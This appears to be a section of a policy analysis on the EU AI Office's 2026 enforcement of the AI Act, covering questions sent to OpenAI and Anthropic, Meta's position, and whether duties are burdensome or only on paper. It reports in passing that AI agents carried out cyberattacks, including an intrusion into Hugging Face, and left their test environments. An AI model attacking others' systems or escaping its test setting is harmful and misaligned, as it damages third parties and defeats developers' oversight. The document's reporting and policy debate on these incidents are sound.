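The office took a clearly new step on 6 November, when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office asked how many there had been, which models were involved and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. The office was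 still analysing the answers to its first requests, and she described formal investigations only as a possibility.

If the Commission goes further, it will first have to show that the Act applies. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exclusion covers the incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. He said this had happened with Hugging Face.

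The official's argument makes practical sense, because an exemption for laboratory work is hard to justify once the work has damaged someone else's systems, but it is weaker as a reading of the law. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception seems meant for planned trials, not escapes. The Commission would have a simpler case over GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, because the exclusion only covers models that are not yet on the market and Sol was OpenAI's flagship at the time. Its case would be harder over the unreleased model that most of the agents used.

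So far, the office has put its most pointed questions to companies whose models had already carried out attacks. Virkkunen's remarks in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* fit this pattern. She said the risks were currently mainly in cybersecurity and described biological weapons as a future danger. She also suspected that some companies' warnings about their own systems were marketing, but said a company that called its system very dangerous should not release it.

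### What happens to Meta

All these powers apply to Meta, even though it refused to sign the Code. The office can fine Meta only for breaching the Act, not for departing from the Code. But because it did not sign, Meta can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

Meta would also be worse off if the Commission decided to fine it. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments made in a code of practice into account when it sets the amount. Those commitments might reduce a signatory's fine, but Meta would have none on systemic risk.

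It is hard to tell whether the office has treated Meta more strictly in practice, because the Commission has not published a list of the companies it wrote to in August. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen mentioned incidents involving Meta's agents to the scientific panel on 9 October. But the follow-up questions in November went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the whole Code, so signing evidently does not spare a company from scrutiny after a serious incident.

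The power to withdraw a model would be of little use once Meta had published the weights, so the office would have to act before the release, possibly without seeing Meta's test results.

### Heavy burdens or duties on paper?

By early December 2026, after four months of enforcement, the Commission had sent letters and, after receiving answers, sent more. It had not publicly announced an evaluation under Article 92, an order to change or withdraw a model, or a fine.

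The enforcement record gives little support to the prediction of heavy burdens. Answering the letters will have taken some work, and Mätzler remarks that the "simple" request was less simple than its title suggests. Nobody outside the companies knows how much time it took, but answering a questionnaire is much less burdensome than the throttling of frontier models that Kaplan warned about. Most of the burden of Article 55 probably comes from the testing that companies do before any official contacts them, which the enforcement record does not measure. The prediction could still come true if the Commission began to hold models back.

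The fear that the duties exist only on paper has somewhat better support. Nearly four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, the AI Office was still asking how many such incidents there had been, although providers must report serious ones without delay. In late November, civil-society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

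The companies did reply, however, and the office asked for more when it was not satisfied, which is how the process is meant to begin under the Act. Slow starts are also normal. Christoph points out that the Commission fined nobody in the first year of its rules for very large online platforms, though it did open formal proceedings against X within months. The AI Office has moved a little more slowly, with fewer people and a harder technical task.

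Evaluating a model would be a better test of whether the AI Office can enforce the duties than sending another round of letters. If the office tested one of the most capable models and found a danger that its developer had missed, the developer would have to respond to evidence it had not produced. Without testing models itself, the office will have to keep relying on information from companies and newspapers.
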